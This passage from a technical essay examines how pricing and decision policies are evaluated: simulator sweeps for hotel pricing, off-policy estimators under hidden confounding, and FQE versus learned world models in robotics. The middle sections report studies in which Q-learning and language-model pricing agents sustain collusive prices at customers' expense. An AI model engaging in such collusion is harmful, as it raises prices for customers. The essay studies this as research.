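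The reported effect sizes cast doubt on the other gains too. The paper measures effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, and gives values from 0.34 to 0.52 for the comparisons reported as significant. With 54 seeds per learner, the test statistic is d × √27, or between 1.8 and 2.7, which corresponds to p-values between about 0.08 and 0.008. A p-value below 0.001 would require an effect size of about 0.65. If the effect sizes are right and the test compared seeds, none of the ten comparisons remains significant after the correction. The test may instead have counted episodes from the same trained policy as independent observations, which would overstate the evidence.

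Even if the effect of 0.52 is real, it would be a weak reason to choose a policy. If results are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen policy from the better learner would beat one from the other learner about 64% of the time. A hotel deploys one list of prices, not the average of 54, so it should run the sweep on the list it plans to use.

The sweep also lacks two comparisons that an owner would want, one with a policy retrained in each shifted market and one with the hotel's existing pricing rule. Without the existing rule, the table can't show whether either learner is worth deploying. The paper suggests that the 12.4% gain during demand shifts could be worth about $1.2 million a year to a hotel with $10 million in revenue. By the same arithmetic, the hotel would lose $960,000 if customers became 15% more sensitive to competitors.

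### Different customer equations

Shen and Jaillet also ran both learners in three simulators whose customers do not follow the multinomial logit. Under that model, when a room type sells out, its customers spread over the remaining options in proportion to those options' popularity. The first simulator uses a nested logit, which lets them move mainly to similar rooms. The second has two segments, 60% business travelers and 40% more price-sensitive leisure travelers. In the third, the business share moves between 20% and 80% over the booking period.

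| Simulated customers | Waiting | Model-assisted | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | $12,950 | $12,646 | −2.3% |
| Two segments | $13,034 | $12,853 | −1.4% |
| Changing segments | $12,839 | $12,504 | −2.6% |

The paper concludes that the choice model helps when its equations are right and consistently hurts when they are wrong. The direction is plausible, since wrong equations fill in wrong outcomes, but the evidence is weak. There were only ten seeds, and the reported standard deviations are between $4,273 and $4,516. If they measure variation between seeds, the standard error of each difference is about $2,000, far larger than any of the differences. Three results in the same direction are also weak evidence, particularly since all three experiments used the same ten seeds.

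In these tests both learners trained in the altered simulator, where the waiting learner could learn from true outcomes, so the gap of 1.4–2.6% is the loss from using the wrong choice model during training. The experiment did not test a finished policy under structural misspecification. A hotel that trains a policy in one simulator and then meets customers who follow different equations could lose far more.

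In a fourth test, a small-looking change had a large effect. Shen and Jaillet added a term β₂(p − p̄)² to each option's attractiveness, where p̄ is the average price and β₂ is negative, so that prices far from the average put customers off. They again compared the two learners, with 20 seeds each.

| Size of the added term | β₂ | Waiting | Model-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $10,330 | $10,657 |
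| Mild | −0.00005 | $402 | −$36 |
| Moderate | −0.0001 | −$1,445 | −$1,707 |
| Severe | −0.0002 | −$2,787 | −$2,969 |

The "mild" term removes 96% of the waiting learner's revenue, about twice the proportion lost when the intercept falls by 15%. The coefficient looks tiny only because it multiplies the squared difference, in dollars, between the price and the average price. If that average is near $625, the middle of the price range, the term reduces the log-odds of booking by about 1.5 at $450 or $800, dividing the odds by about 4.6. The term has no effect at $625, so it is surprising that neither learner kept more revenue by staying near that price.

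Filling in missing outcomes does not cause most of the damage, because the waiting learner never fills them in and its performance drops almost as much. The gap between the learners is largest for the mild term, at $438, and shrinks to $182 for the severe one. Labels like "mild" and "15%" are a poor guide to how severe a shift is.

### What an off-policy evaluation would have needed

The bookings used for fitting are real, but the simulator generates every response to a new policy. Shen and Jaillet therefore caution that this is "not live deployment or off-policy evaluation on logged data."

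Off-policy evaluation of the same policies would have required data on the rooms left, the price, whether the customer booked, and the final revenue after cancellations for each pricing opportunity. The paper describes its 61,619 records as bookings. If they exclude customers who saw a price and left, they contain little direct evidence about how price affects the chance of a booking, even if they are informative about cancellations.

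To check support and hidden confounding, the analyst would also have needed to know how the hotel set its old prices. The 26 inventory levels above zero and 13 prices make 338 combinations. An even spread would put about 180 records in each, but a hotel that raises its price as it fills up would leave many combinations almost empty. The old pricing rule probably also depended on the date and on competitors' prices, which the evaluation would have to adjust for even though the learned policies ignore them.

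The Expedia data that Xu and colleagues used come closer to what an analyst needs. Each record describes one hotel shown in one search, including details of the visitor and the search, the hotel's features, competitors' prices, the displayed price and whether the visitor booked. Xu and colleagues also created a shift in the data by training policies on one- to three-star hotels and testing them on four- and five-star ones. This shift reflects real differences between hotels, whereas the analyst chooses the factors in a simulator sweep.

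With a suitable log, OPE could have added the missing comparison with the hotel's existing prices. It could also have tested the unshifted row of the table by checking whether the simulator's $11,502 and $11,387 were close to what the two learners' policies would have earned from past guests. If the log covered a weak season, an evaluation on those dates alone could have checked whether revenue halves when demand softens. The log might have had nothing comparable to a market with half the usual demand intercept, in which case the simulator would still have been necessary.

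### Simulators with competitors that react

Varying competitor sensitivity over a range does not change the competitor's pricing rule, but some simulators model that rule as well. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents*, built a simulator with two 100-room hotels selling over 30 days. The competitor follows a fixed rule that raises its price as its rooms run out, as the stay date approaches and as the market strengthens. If the learner undercuts it, the competitor sells fewer rooms and sets different prices later, so the learner's policy changes the market the learner faces.

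Policies that earn similar revenue in this simulator can fill and price rooms very differently. One deep Q-network earned about 104 per available room by selling 95% of its rooms at an average of 109. A policy trained to stay close to the competitor's pricing earned 108 by selling 77% of its rooms at an average of about 140. The revenues differ by only 4%, but the first hotel has many more rooms to clean and far fewer left for late bookers. Zhu and Chang of Blossom AI treat resemblance to the competitor as a sign of good pricing. An owner who disagrees can still use their checks of occupancy, average rate and the mix of prices.

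Zhu and Chang (2026) followed up in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* by enlarging the learner's hotel to 120 rooms. A policy that combined imitation with revenue learning earned 0.76 more per available room than pure imitation (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 1.40). The two policies did not clearly differ with 80 or 60 rooms. The competitor's rule stayed the same in all these tests, so they don't show how the policies would handle a competitor that followed a different rule.

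*Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues, 2018) varied the opponents much more, in a contest that ran eight submitted pricing algorithms through 5,000 simulated markets. In each market, every pair of algorithms competed for 1,000 periods, and then all eight competed together for another 1,000. The algorithms had no advance information about demand or about each other. None was best in every setting. Algorithms based on linear demand models did very well against one opponent but poorly against seven. An 11-line program that mostly matched the lowest recent price was very hard to beat.

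These algorithms kept learning as they competed, so the contest did not test frozen policies. But it shows that a ranking from a two-seller simulator may not hold in a busier market. Many simulator studies would not detect such a change. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma, 2026), for example, trains three sellers together in a retail simulator with competition intensity fixed at one value, then ranks the training methods by the profits the sellers earn in that same market. The ranking may be right, but the study provides no evidence that it would hold against other competitors.

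### Trained policies against unfamiliar opponents

When two pricing algorithms train together, each becomes part of the other's environment. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested what happens when the opponent changes. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation. Each seller chose among 20 prices after seeing both sellers' prices from the previous period, and training lasted more than two million periods on average.

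The researchers measured profit with a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 if the sellers price like a single monopolist. During training, the average index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. The researchers then froze the policies and paired sellers from separate training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The index fell to about zero. In their demand model, a fall from 0.8 to zero cuts profit by about 29%.

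The policies failed because each had adapted to one partner's behavior. Suppose two pairs of sellers both settle on a price of 120. After a price cut, both sellers in the first pair charge 100 for a day before returning to 120, while those in the second pair both have to charge 90 first. If a seller from one pair is matched with a seller from the other, each may keep its price low because the other never charges the price that triggers a return to 120. Eschenbaum and colleagues found this kind of variation even among pairs that had settled on the same high price.

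*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports a similar collapse, with the index falling from 0.669 to 0.134 over 2,000 random matchings of sellers from 1,024 trained pairs. The index still fell to 0.138 when the two sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so agreement on the price level did not help.

A parameter sweep can miss this failure if the simulator keeps the training partner. When Eschenbaum and colleagues also changed the opponent's costs, the index fell by 72% on average, but it collapsed almost completely with an unfamiliar opponent whose costs were identical. The size of a parameter change was therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar the market was to the policy.

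A hotel should not have counted on some of this lost profit, since it came from keeping prices above the competitive level at customers' expense. But a forecast based on the training simulator would still have been far too high. Letting the policies keep learning restored much of the profit, but it took so many periods that Eschenbaum and colleagues consider it infeasible in a real market. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) accounts for continued learning by evaluating each trained policy together with its update rule. It finds that when sellers choose these combinations strategically, unequal costs substantially suppress collusion.

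Policies transferred better when they observed less. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each seller see only its own last price, the index was almost the same with a new opponent as in training, although it was high only for some cost levels. The hotel study's learned policies share this advantage because they set prices based on the rooms left, so they can't depend on one competitor's signals. But they also can't respond when a competitor changes its price.

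Language models used as pricing agents depend on their opponents in the same way. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents reached sustained collusion after about 195 rounds on average. When a language-model agent played against a pre-trained Q-learning agent, no run of up to 1,000 rounds reached sustained collusion, because the Q-learning agent did not respond to the language model's attempts to raise prices.

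Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that language-model agents earned more than standard learning algorithms by adapting faster. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the competitor's price to work out what every alternative price would have earned. Agents that saw the full price history and named one price per period could keep prices high against copies of themselves, while agents that saw summaries and periodically chose a mix of prices moved toward competitive levels. The policy to test for a language-model agent includes its prompt, memory and decision format, because changing any of them could change the result.

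A hotel can easily add unfamiliar competitors to its own simulator. It can save competitors from separate training runs, add simple rules such as matching the lowest price, and run the frozen candidate against each one before changing any demand parameters. If the candidate does well only against the competitor it trained with, a sweep around that competitor will misrepresent its robustness.

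## Testing off-policy estimators on simulated logs

A simulator can test an off-policy estimator as well as a policy. The researcher runs one policy in the simulator to produce a log, uses the estimator to estimate a second policy's value from that log alone, and then runs the second policy in the same simulator to find its true value. The difference between the estimate and the true value is the estimator's error. Repeating this with different simulator parameters shows when the estimator becomes inaccurate.

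Real logs rarely allow this comparison. As *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains, they lack the outcomes of actions that nobody took, so researchers usually validate off-policy methods on synthetic or partly synthetic data.

In a simple example, a simulated hotel has a concert nearby on half of all nights. At a price of 120, customers buy with probability 0.6 on concert nights and 0.3 on other nights, so the true value of always charging 120 is 54 per customer. The manager charges 120 on 80% of concert nights and 20% of other nights, but the log doesn't record concerts. Of the logged nights at 120, 80% had a concert, so 54% of customers bought and average revenue was 64.8 per customer. An estimator that uses only the log therefore overestimates this value by 10.8. The error disappears if the researcher changes the simulation so that the manager ignores concerts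 when setting prices.

### Building the test worlds

A simulated test needs candidate policies that are neither trivially easy nor impossible to tell apart. The advertising simulator in *Beyond IPS* (2026) adjusts each candidate until it earns between 0.95 and 1.20 times as much as the logging policy. It separately sets how much the candidates overlap with the log, so that the effective sample size is 25% to 85% of the records. A researcher can then tell whether an estimator fails because the gains are small or because too few records are relevant.

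In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study how to choose which of several simulators, or several FQE runs with different settings, to trust. They create 15 versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with different gravity and 15 with different amounts of random noise. One version stands in for the real world and produces a log of 3,200 steps. Each selection method then uses the log to pick the version that should best predict the value of a new policy. Before running the test, they check that the policies' values change with gravity, since otherwise even a random pick would look accurate.

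Picking the right version was hardest when the candidates differed moderately, because nearly identical versions all give about the right answer and very different ones are easy to tell apart. When the candidates didn't include the true version, errors grew as the candidates differed more from it. Choosing the version with the best next-step predictions, which many analysts would do by default, worked badly when the true environment was noisy. All the versions share Hopper's equations, so these tests cover errors in the simulator's parameters but not in the form of its equations.

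### Sample size, horizon and wrong models

A home-visiting simulation in Rawat's survey shows how estimators perform when nothing is missing from the log. It scores a family's functioning on a five-point scale. A visit has a cost but raises the chance of improvement in the next period from 15% to 45%. The logging policy visits with a probability between 20% and 60%, depending on need. The target policy visits the two neediest groups 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time.

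The table gives root mean squared errors over 500 repetitions. Marginalized importance sampling weights each state by the ratio of how often the two policies reach it, instead of multiplying weights along the whole sequence.

| Estimator | Error, 2,000 sequences of 16 decisions | Error as a share of the true value, 500 sequences of 64 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.11 | 3% |
| Marginalized importance sampling | 0.21 | 13% |
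| Doubly robust, self-normalized | 0.34 | 21% |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 124% |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | 0.46 | 29% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.60 | 206% |
| Importance sampling on whole sequences | 1.56 | 285% |

At 64 decisions, the ordinary doubly robust estimate typically has an error larger than the value it estimates. The direct method is much more accurate, but it has an unusual advantage because the model it fits has the same form as the simulator.

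Error shrinks at the usual rate as data grows, roughly halving when the number of sequences quadruples. With 16 decisions per sequence, going from 500 sequences to 2,000 cut the doubly robust estimator's error from 0.76 to 0.37 and the direct method's from 0.21 to 0.11.

Rawat then gave the estimators a wrong value model, using 500 sequences. The direct method's estimates were 0.38 too high on average, while the doubly robust estimates averaged close to the correct value. The direct method was still more accurate in a typical run, with an error of 0.41 compared with 0.78. More data would shrink the doubly robust error but not the direct method's bias, so by my arithmetic the two would be about equally accurate at 2,000 sequences.

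Wrong logging probabilities caused far larger errors. Per-decision importance sampling overestimated the value by 79 on average. The doubly robust estimator, with a correct value model, showed no clear bias, but its typical error rose from 0.76 to 6.4. Double robustness protects against bias in the average over many logs, but an owner with only one log can still get an estimate that is far off.

### Separating good policies from poor ones

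An owner may need OPE only to screen out weak candidates. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) test this use in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*. They ask whether data from an ordinary A/B test can justify switching to an adaptive policy, which chooses a treatment for each customer and keeps learning from the results.

Six simulated A/B tests each had 3,000 customers, split evenly at random between two treatments. In one test, one of the treatments raises the response rate from 10% to 80% in one customer segment, does nothing in a second and lowers it from 80% to 10% in a third. The policies were ranked by doubly robust estimates, then run in a simulator with the same response rates as the tests.

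OPE correctly distinguished adaptive policies from fixed ones in the five tests where the best treatment depended on the customer. With the three segments, adaptive policies earned about 0.70 per customer in the simulator and fixed ones about 0.47. The sixth test had no customer information, so adaptive policies had no advantage over always giving the better treatment.

OPE did not reliably rank the adaptive policies, because their values were close and OPE evaluates a frozen rule, whereas these policies keep changing. The simulated runs were also noisy. In one run, an adaptive policy earned 0.720 per customer and the best possible rule earned 0.678, a difference that can only be due to luck.

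This is encouraging evidence for coarse screening, but the conditions were easy. The logging probabilities were known, the market didn't change, and the adaptive policies had a large advantage, whereas the better price in the hotel chain's worked log earned only 8% more.

### Hidden factors in debt collection

A log that omits something the decision-maker knew is a harder problem. Rawat simulates a retailer whose promotions depend on unrecorded consumer sentiment, and the bias of a naive estimate grows steadily with that dependence. At the strongest setting, Rawat's parameters imply that 68% of customers who receive a promotion move to the next stage of buying, compared with 61.5% if everyone received one. Adjusting for market conditions, which the retailer does record, removes the bias, but many logs will lack a variable that allows this correction.

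*JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) presents a debt-collection simulator built to study cases like this. It cites two benchmarks from 2021: COBS, which compares estimators across reinforcement learning settings, and DOPE, which supplies policies and matching data sets. JUBILEE adds a switch that lets hidden factors influence the logged decisions.

Each simulated world has a million loans. Every month, the lender can leave a late borrower alone or contact them by text message, app message, phone or field visit, offering a discount of up to 55% to settle. If the lender recovers the loan within nine months, the decision's score is the balance minus the discount. Otherwise, the score is zero.

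Borrowers have three hidden traits that affect recovery, including payment friction, which makes it less likely. A switch controls whether the traits also affect the lender's choices. When it is on, the lender visits high-friction borrowers more often, as a collector might after hearing about a problem that isn't recorded in the database.

A strength parameter sets how much the hidden traits vary. At a strength of 1, a borrower one standard deviation above average in friction has about 45% lower monthly odds of recovery and 1.7 times the odds of receiving a visit instead of a text message. At a strength of 0.2, the odds of recovery are 11% lower and the odds of a visit are 1.1 times as high.

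Prado and colleagues ran 17 configurations, with 190 runs in total. They found each target policy's true value by simulating it on three fresh populations of a million borrowers. The table gives average errors in dollars per decision, with standard errors after the ± sign. The last column uses only decisions that the lender made at random.

| Strength | Visit policy, doubly robust | As a share of true value | Text policy, doubly robust | Visit policy, random decisions only |
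|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, switch off | −3.1 ± 4.0 | −1% | −0.2 ± 5.8 | +9.3 ± 13.3 |
| 0.2 | −7.9 ± 3.9 | −3% | +2.8 ± 5.8 | −1.4 ± 10.8 |
| 0.4 | −14.2 ± 3.8 | −6% | +3.8 ± 5.4 | +3.0 ± 10.4 |
| 0.6 | −26.4 ± 3.1 | −10% | +4.0 ± 6.1 | +8.3 ± 12.0 |
| 1.0 | −61.4 ± 2.6 | −23% | +5.4 ± 6.1 | +9.1 ± 14.0 |
| 1.4 | −86.8 ± 3.7 | −34% | +1.9 ± 6.8 | +2.5 ± 12.8 |
| 1.8 | −120.7 ± 5.2 | −44% | −2.6 ± 6.5 | −10.5 ± 16.1 |

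Visits look bad in the log because the lender visits borrowers who were less likely to pay anyway. The decision to send a text message doesn't depend directly on the hidden traits, and estimates of the effect of text messages stay close to the truth. Estimates from the same log can therefore be reliable for one policy and badly wrong for another.

The strengths are not perfectly comparable, because Prado and colleagues lowered the baseline recovery rate at strengths of 1.0 and above to keep about 4% of loans recovering each year. But the three lowest strengths share a baseline, and the error still more than triples between 0.2 and 0.6. The switch also changes how the lender treats loans at different stages of lateness, so turning it on does more than add hidden information.

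These parameters don't come from a real loan portfolio. The experiment shows that hidden factors can cause errors this large and how the errors grow, but it can't show how often real logs have the problem. A lender would have to ask its own collectors how much they know that isn't in the database, and whether a strength of 0.2 or 1.0 better describes their work.

### Why the estimators agreed

Five estimators gave values for the visit policy within $0.30 of each other, even when all of them were more than $100 too low. Their agreement follows from algebra and does not confirm that the values are accurate, though an analyst could easily take it that way.

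All five use the same table, which sorts loans into 36 contexts by lateness and balance. In context x, let nₓ be the number of records, mₓ the number with the target action and r̄ₓ the average score of those mₓ records. The analyst estimates the logging probability by counting, as mₓ/nₓ. Each matching record therefore gets a weight of nₓ/mₓ, and the importance sampling estimate is

(1/n) Σₓ mₓ · (nₓ/mₓ) · r̄ₓ = (1/n) Σₓ nₓ r̄ₓ.

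The right-hand side is the direct method, which predicts r̄ₓ for every loan in context x. The weights add up to Σₓ nₓ = n, so self-normalizing changes nothing. If the doubly robust estimator uses some other prediction r̂ₓ, its estimate is

(1/n) Σₓ nₓ r̂ₓ + (1/n) Σₓ nₓ (r̄ₓ − r̂ₓ),

and r̂ₓ cancels, leaving the same number again. The fifth estimator is also doubly robust and differs only in r̂ₓ, so it agrees too. The remaining differences of a few cents come from sample splitting and empty cells.

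The simulated hotel gives the same result. The manager charges 120 on 500 of 1,000 nights and makes 270 sales at that price. The direct method returns 270 × 120/500 = 64.8. Importance sampling gives each night priced at 120 a weight of 2 and returns 2 × 270 × 120/1,000 = 64.8. The other methods must also return 64.8, although the true value is 54.

The same caution applies to a simulator fitted to the log. Rawat notes that when the fitted model is a simple table, running the target policy in it gives the same value estimate as backward regression. If the simulator and FQE both use the same table, their agreement is not independent evidence.

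More flexible estimators didn't solve the problem. Prado and colleagues also ran an 80-run paired study at a strength of 1, with 20 random seeds for each combination of world (A or B) and switch setting (on or off). In world A, each contact channel is equally effective at every stage of lateness. In world B, visits become the most effective channel once a loan is 90 days late. With the switch on, estimators that used gradient-boosted trees and 15 recorded loan and borrower attributes still gave estimates for the visit policy that were $43 to $55 too low.

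The disagreement among these estimators was not a sign of hidden confounding either. In world A, the highest and lowest estimates for the visit policy were $26 apart on average with the hidden-confounding switch off and $19 apart with it on.

Alves and colleagues report that the doubly robust estimator's confidence interval overlapped that of the estimator with the highest estimate in all 38 combinations of test and policy, and they take this as support for using the doubly robust estimator. The overlap is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate, because the highest estimate may itself be inaccurate. The estimates may well be right, since the data were randomized, but Alves and colleagues could have compared them with the true values from their simulator.

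The confidence intervals did not reveal the error either. In the paired study, nominal 90% doubly robust intervals for the visit policy contained the true value in 17 or 18 of 20 runs with the switch off, but in only 2 of 20 with it on. Even with the switch off, intervals for the direct method were only about $1 wide and almost never contained the true value if the analyst treated the fitted model as exact. Refitting the model in every resample widened them to about $70, and they then contained the true value in 18 or 19 of 20 runs.

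### The value and cost of random decisions

In most of the runs, the lender made 8% of its decisions at random and marked them in the log. Hidden traits can't influence a random draw, so estimates from these decisions showed no clear bias at any strength.

Estimates based only on the random decisions that matched the target policy were much less precise than the doubly robust estimates. The lender spread its roughly 59,000 random decisions over 44 combinations of channel and discount, so only about 1,350 matched a given target policy. Few of these loans recovered, so each estimate depends on perhaps a few dozen recoveries. In runs with different amounts of outcome noise, the intervals for the visit policy were $168 to $186 wide, about three times as wide as the doubly robust intervals.

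In a single run, the unbiased estimate was therefore not clearly better than the doubly robust estimate. With the switch on, its typical error for the visit policy was $62 in world A and $51 in world B, compared with $60 and $59 for the doubly robust estimate.

If the simulated hotel sets its price by coin toss on 8% of nights, a log of 1,000 nights includes about 40 on which the toss set the price at 120. The average revenue on those nights has a standard error of about 9, close to the bias of about 10 in the full log. With a log of 100,000 nights, the standard error falls below 1, but the bias remains.

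The lender could also have randomized among only the three combinations of channel and discount that the three new policies in the paired study use. This would have produced about 15 times as many matches for each policy, and intervals of just under $50 instead of about $180.

Randomizing 8% of decisions lowered the lender's average score by $1.66 per decision in world A and $1.41 in world B, or only about 0.5%. Prado and colleagues did not measure the cost in cash, and a hotel's cost would depend on which prices it tried.

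Estimators could also use expert judgments about what would have happened under the new policy. A direct method trained on perfect answers from the simulator had almost no error. When the answers were noisy and too high by a quarter of the largest average score in the table, the estimates for the visit policy were more than $200 too high. Experts would have to be very well calibrated to be worth using this way.

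### From a wrong estimate to a wrong choice

Whether the error leads to a bad decision depends on what the lender wants. The paired study compares the incumbent with three new policies. One always visits and offers a 27.5% discount, and another always sends a text message with a 12.5% discount. The staged policy texts with a 2.5% discount until a loan is 90 days late, then visits with a 27.5% discount. These are their true values in world A with the switch on, in dollars per decision:

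| Policy | Score | Cash received |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 288.0 | 208.5 |
| Always visit | 271.0 | 225.8 |
| Always text | 301.1 | 209.3 |
| Staged | 314.3 | 209.9 |

In all 80 runs, the visit policy has the lowest score but brings in the most cash. Cash is the amount borrowers paid, while the score subtracts the first discount even if the borrower later settles under a different offer. The score therefore penalizes a policy that starts with a large discount.

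Underestimating the visit policy does little harm to the score because that policy is the worst option. Underestimation matters more for the staged policy because it also uses visits. Hidden factors reduced the staged policy's estimated lead over texting by $17.50 in world A, more than its true lead of $13.20. The doubly robust estimator picked the staged policy in 8 of 20 runs, compared with 12 when the switch was off.

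Under cash, the same error keeps the doubly robust estimator from reliably picking the best policy, which is the visit policy. With the switch off, the estimator picked it in 11 of 20 runs in world A and 8 of 20 in world B. With the switch on, it did so once in world A and never in world B. Estimates from the random decisions picked the visit policy in 6 runs in world A and 4 in world B, about as often as a random choice among four policies would. Their average selection regret was lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

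Success counts like these can also make a poor estimator look good. In the 190-run grid, texting had the best score in every run, so a method that ignored the data and always chose texting would have been right every time. A direct method that ignored all information about the loans chose correctly in 145 of the 165 runs with random decisions, compared with 106 for the doubly robust estimator.

Neither objective includes the cost of contacting borrowers. In world A with the switch on, always visiting brings in $15.90 more per decision than the staged policy, but in world B it brings in only $5.80 more. If the extra visits cost more than the added cash, the lender would be wrong to choose the visit policy, even with a perfect estimate of the cash it brings in.

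## Comparing and combining the two methods on the same policies

A team with both a simulator and logged data can test every candidate policy both ways, and the two tests will sometimes disagree about which policy is best. The most direct evidence about which test to trust comes from robotics, where researchers can run a policy many times to find its true value and compare that with each estimate, but the results of these comparisons conflict.

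Most of the simulators in these comparisons are models fitted to logged data. Running a policy in such a model is itself a form of off-policy evaluation, so the comparison is between estimating the policy's value by generating new trajectories and estimating it without generating any.

### Robot arms: FQE was more accurate

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adapted FQE to robot arms that work from camera images. It added a pretrained vision model to turn the images into features, and another model to predict from the last image whether the robot had succeeded, since robot logs often don't record this. The method computes which action the policy would take in each logged situation but never runs the policy on the robot.

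They compared this with three video world models, learned simulators that generate the images that would follow each action. All four methods used the same 750 recorded attempts for each group of ten tasks, of which two thirds were human demonstrations and the rest were attempts by partly trained policies. The table gives the error as a share of the policy's true value.

| Tasks (maximum steps) | RoboFQE | Cosmos 2.5-AC | Ctrl-World | WorldGym |
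|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (220) | 3.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 24.2% |
| Object (280) | 4.6% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal (300) | 2.3% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 50.0% |
| Long (520) | 5.6% | 54.4% | 58.8% | 69.2% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the jump on the longest tasks to compounding error. A world model generates each stretch of video from images it has already generated, so early flaws affect everything later. The same seems to happen on chains of five tasks from another benchmark. The policy completed 4.32 tasks on average, while FQE estimated 3.61 and the best world model estimated 1.59.

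The 54% figure also depends on how the study measures value. It discounts a success by 1% for every step taken. On the longest tasks, the policy succeeded 43% of the time but its value was only 0.029, as expected if every success took about 270 steps. A world model with exactly the right success rate would still estimate only half the true value if its successes came 70 steps late. On a real arm, with attempts of about 500 steps and no discounting, the gap was much smaller, with an error of 7.5% ± 5 points for FQE and 10.3% ± 10 points for the best world model.

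FQE's error rose to between 19% and 31% when the log contained only human demonstrations, because these mostly succeed and so include few examples of actions that lead to failure. The world models got worse too, with errors above 100% on several groups of tasks. A hotel log that contains bookings but no refusals would also lack examples of failure.

Actions missing from the log caused a failure that is harder to notice. Deng and colleagues added a policy that moved at random and never succeeded. On the Spatial tasks, FQE estimated its value at 0.18 to 0.25, although its true value was zero. An analyst could not have spotted the error from the estimate alone, because a trained policy on those tasks had a true value of 0.20. Adding the random policy lowered the correlation between estimated and true values from 0.93 to 0.54.

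### Running robots: the learned model chose better

Ariq and Ahmad got the opposite result in the study that contains the ranking identity described earlier. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated tasks, running and walking, and fitted a set of five dynamics models to 500,000 recorded steps. They then ran each policy 128 times in the learned models, for 500 steps each time. To measure selection regret, they repeatedly drew pools of 8 to 32 policies and picked the policy with the highest estimate from each pool.

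Choosing by FQE gave a normalized regret of 0.189 on the running task and 0.131 on the walking task, while choosing by the learned model gave 0.0004 and 0.069. The model also ranked all the policies close to their true order, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80. On the walking task, though, its regret rose from 0.047 with pools of 8 policies to 0.083 with pools of 32, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a policy that the model badly overrates.

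*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) compares FQE with an ordinary one-step model and with a new method, also called STITCH-OPE. A one-step model predicts the next state, feeds that prediction back in, and repeats this until the run ends. STITCH-OPE uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible sequence, to generate eight steps at once, and then joins the sequences. It steers each sequence toward actions the target policy would take and away from those typical of the logging policy.

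The table shows their selection regret, also on a normalized scale.

| Task (steps) | FQE | One-step model | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (768) | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Walker (768) | 0.23 | 0.05 | < 0.01 |
| Half-cheetah (768) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Acrobot (256) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Pendulum (196) | 0.03 | 0.07 | < 0.01 |

The one-step model did better than FQE on the long tasks and worse on the short ones, the opposite of what we would expect if compounding error determined which method did better.

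The eight-step pieces are a compromise. Goli and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with κʷ, where κ is the largest ratio between the target and logging policies' probabilities for any action, and w is the length of a piece. If κ is 2, κʷ is 256 for eight steps and a 232-digit number for a whole run of 768 steps. Very short pieces also have a drawback, because the method has to join more of them. The bound also assumes support, and without it the method can generate trajectories that could never happen.

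### What could explain the disagreement

The number of steps matters less than Deng and colleagues' results suggest. Video models failed on tasks of about 500 steps, but models of running robots worked well at 500 and often at 768. Goli and colleagues also varied the horizon on the hopper task from 128 to 1,000 steps. The one-step model's error grew proportionally faster than FQE's, as expected if errors compound, but stayed lower at every length.

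What the model has to predict probably matters more. A running robot's state is a short list of positions and velocities, while a video model has to generate every image, and a small flaw in an image can hide whether the gripper is holding the block. The arm also gets a single reward for finishing, so one bad stretch of video can turn a success into a failure. The running robot gets a reward at each step, which gives errors more chance to average out.

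Coverage especially affects FQE. Deng and colleagues evaluated policies that had learned from the same demonstrations as those in the log, so the log usually covered their actions. For the three longest tasks in the table above, Goli and colleagues used logs from policies of middling ability to evaluate ten policies of varying ability. Amad and van der Schaar gave FQE very good coverage by generating the data with the candidate policies. FQE then had lower regret than an ordinary learned simulator on four of six tasks, even though they reported the simulator's best-performing design for each task. On the most complex task, a four-legged robot, FQE always chose the best policy, while the simulator had a regret of 7.1.

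The results also depend on implementation. When Deng and colleagues replaced their pretrained vision model with one trained from scratch, FQE's error rose from 5.6% to 32.1% on the longest tasks and was higher than the best video model's on two of the other three task groups. Ariq and Ahmad describe their dynamics model in much more detail than their FQE implementation, so poor tuning could account for some of FQE's regret. None of these studies shows that one method is better in general.

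A hotel's state (rooms left, days to arrival, two prices) looks more like the runner's than like video, and a sale always removes exactly one room, which favors a model. But a hotel may have a competitor that reacts to it, and a manager may have chosen the logged actions using information missing from the log. Neither was true of these robots, and either could reverse the order again.

### Arguments besides accuracy

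Amad and van der Schaar argue for simulation mainly because people can inspect it. FQE returns a number, whereas a simulator shows the policy's decisions and their results. A revenue manager might see that a policy fills the hotel with tour groups in March and turns away regular guests in April, which the reward may not penalize. Experts can also discard a simulation that breaks a known constraint, such as one that sells 130 rooms in a hotel with 100.

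However, inspection catches only errors that look wrong. In the toy market with a matching competitor, every booking in the fixed-competitor simulator looks ordinary. Discarding impossible runs can also distort the average. If most of them have strong demand, dropping them makes every policy look worse, especially one that does well when demand is strong. The owner does better to fix the simulator than to discard the runs.

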